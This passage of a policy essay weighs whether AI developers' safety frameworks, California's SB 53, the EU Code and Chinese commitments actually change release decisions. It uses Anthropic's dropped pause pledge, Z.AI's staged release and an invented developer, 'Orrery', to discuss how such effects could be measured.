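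But a developer that believed its model could help someone make a pathogen would have good reasons to add filters even without a framework. It would want to prevent an attack, and it would fear lawsuits and losing customers. The framework may have made the company look for the danger early and have the safeguards ready. That would be valuable, but it is a smaller effect than making a company do something it would rather not do.

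A promise to pause is more demanding, because a company that keeps it can lose its place in the market. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The main argument for such a change, which METR recognised in 2023, is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a similar argument on 30 November. OpenAI called for developers to prove their safeguards before each new capability threshold, under shared rules that would keep cautious companies from losing out commercially.

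Critics answer that if every company waits for its rivals, nobody pauses first. Both arguments can be correct. A lone pause may achieve little, which is a good reason for common rules, but a company that removes its own promise before those rules exist leaves nothing in its place. The removal is also mixed evidence about whether frameworks change what companies do. Companies have little reason to delete a promise they expect never to affect them, so Anthropic may have taken its pledge seriously. But it was still able to delete the pledge when keeping it began to look burdensome.

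SB 53 had been in force for less than two months at the time. The law makes such a rewrite public but doesn't prevent it. Suppose Orrery, the invented developer, promised in its California framework to withhold a dangerous model, then changed the promise to apply only if no rival sells a similar one. Orrery must publish its reasons for the change, but the law then holds it only to the weaker promise.

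Even that publicity may not extend to voluntary commitments. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI keeps its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework. If a promise to halt appears only in the voluntary document, a company could argue that it may delete the promise without giving California any justification. This could soon matter at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI says it needs a broader approach, but SB 53 does not require that and, on this reading, does not require OpenAI to explain the changes.

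The EU Code wouldn't have prevented Orrery from rewriting its promise either, but it would have limited the effect. Even without a pledge to pause, the Code would still require Orrery to judge the risk acceptable before going ahead. Orrery would also have to defend its new criteria to the AI Office, which wants companies to use exceptions based on what rivals do only in rare circumstances. But Orrery makes the first judgement, so the rule would stop a release only if Orrery applied it honestly or the Commission intervened. In February 2026 the Commission didn't yet have the power to intervene.

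### Release decisions in China

Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 is a documented case of a Chinese developer holding back a model's weights while it tested the model. The companion framework that describes this release came out afterwards, so it can't have prompted the delay. The Shanghai framework's general advice might have prompted it, as might the industry commitments, which call for appropriate measures when companies release models openly. Z.AI also had a commercial reason to delay the weights, because it could charge for access to its own service before anyone could run the model elsewhere.

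To show that a safety limit affected the release, outsiders would need to know what test result would have made Z.AI keep the weights private. Z.AI's account gives the order of events but not that result, and a developer that had always planned to publish could have followed the same steps.

If another Chinese developer's model paper has no section on severe risks, that is poor evidence that the company didn't test for them, because a company can run tests without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly did. As an invented example, suppose that eight of sixteen developers test their models for help with pathogens, and only two of those eight publish what they find. Six of the fourteen silent companies would then have run the tests, so the chance that a given silent company tested would be 43%, compared with 50% before learning that it was silent.

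The absence of an announced delay is equally weak evidence. If a Chinese company held back a model for two months after a bad result, the commitments would not require it to tell anyone. An outsider who noticed the delay might blame the state's content review or a shortage of chips.

Open releases provide better evidence because anyone can examine the weights. Engineers could remove a downloaded Chinese model's refusals, and independent biologists could then run Orrery's pathogen trial on it. If the model gave novices serious help, its developer had either missed the danger or found it and released the model anyway. The result would show that the developer's commitments hadn't prevented the release, though it wouldn't reveal the developer's reasons.

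### Separating a framework from everything else

Most of the evidence about companies' motives comes from the companies themselves, and they choose which decisions to publicise. OpenAI, for example, has much more reason to describe a pause as the result of careful planning than to announce that a manager reread a threshold and decided that a model fell just below it. The public record therefore probably overrepresents cases in which a framework seemed to work.

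Companies also tend to write down what they already intend to do. If Orrery had booked its biologists for a hundred hours before it wrote its framework, its conduct would match its promise perfectly, but not because of the framework. This problem is especially serious for SB 53, because developers choose their own promises.

A useful test would compare the change at a company after a duty took effect with the change over the same period at a similar company without that duty. Suppose Orrery averaged 60 hours of outside testing per model in 2025 and 100 in 2026, after SB 53 began, while a comparable developer below the law's revenue line went from 55 to 90. Orrery's increase would be 40 hours and the other developer's 35, so most of Orrery's increase probably came from something that affected both, such as the Hugging Face attack. The law would account for only about five hours.

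Even this comparison has problems. Few developers with less than $500 million in revenue train frontier models, and Orrery may have increased its testing in 2025 because it expected the law. A smaller company might also copy Orrery's methods to win customers. The law would then have helped both companies, and the comparison would understate its effect.

Results close to a threshold could be more informative. If Orrery adds safeguards when its volunteers do 2.1 times as well with a model, but not when they do 1.9 times as well, the written limit of two is probably the reason, since the danger is almost the same. If its safeguards increase gradually with the danger, its managers may be using ordinary judgement and citing the threshold afterwards. OpenAI's different monitoring rules for Sol and Astra are a rough version of this test, though Astra was much more capable than Sol rather than only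 slightly over the threshold.

A proper study of whether frameworks change what developers do would need dated test results for many models, including those never released, and a record of what managers decided each time. Developers have those records. The EU AI Office can ask signatories for much of this information, while California routinely receives much less.
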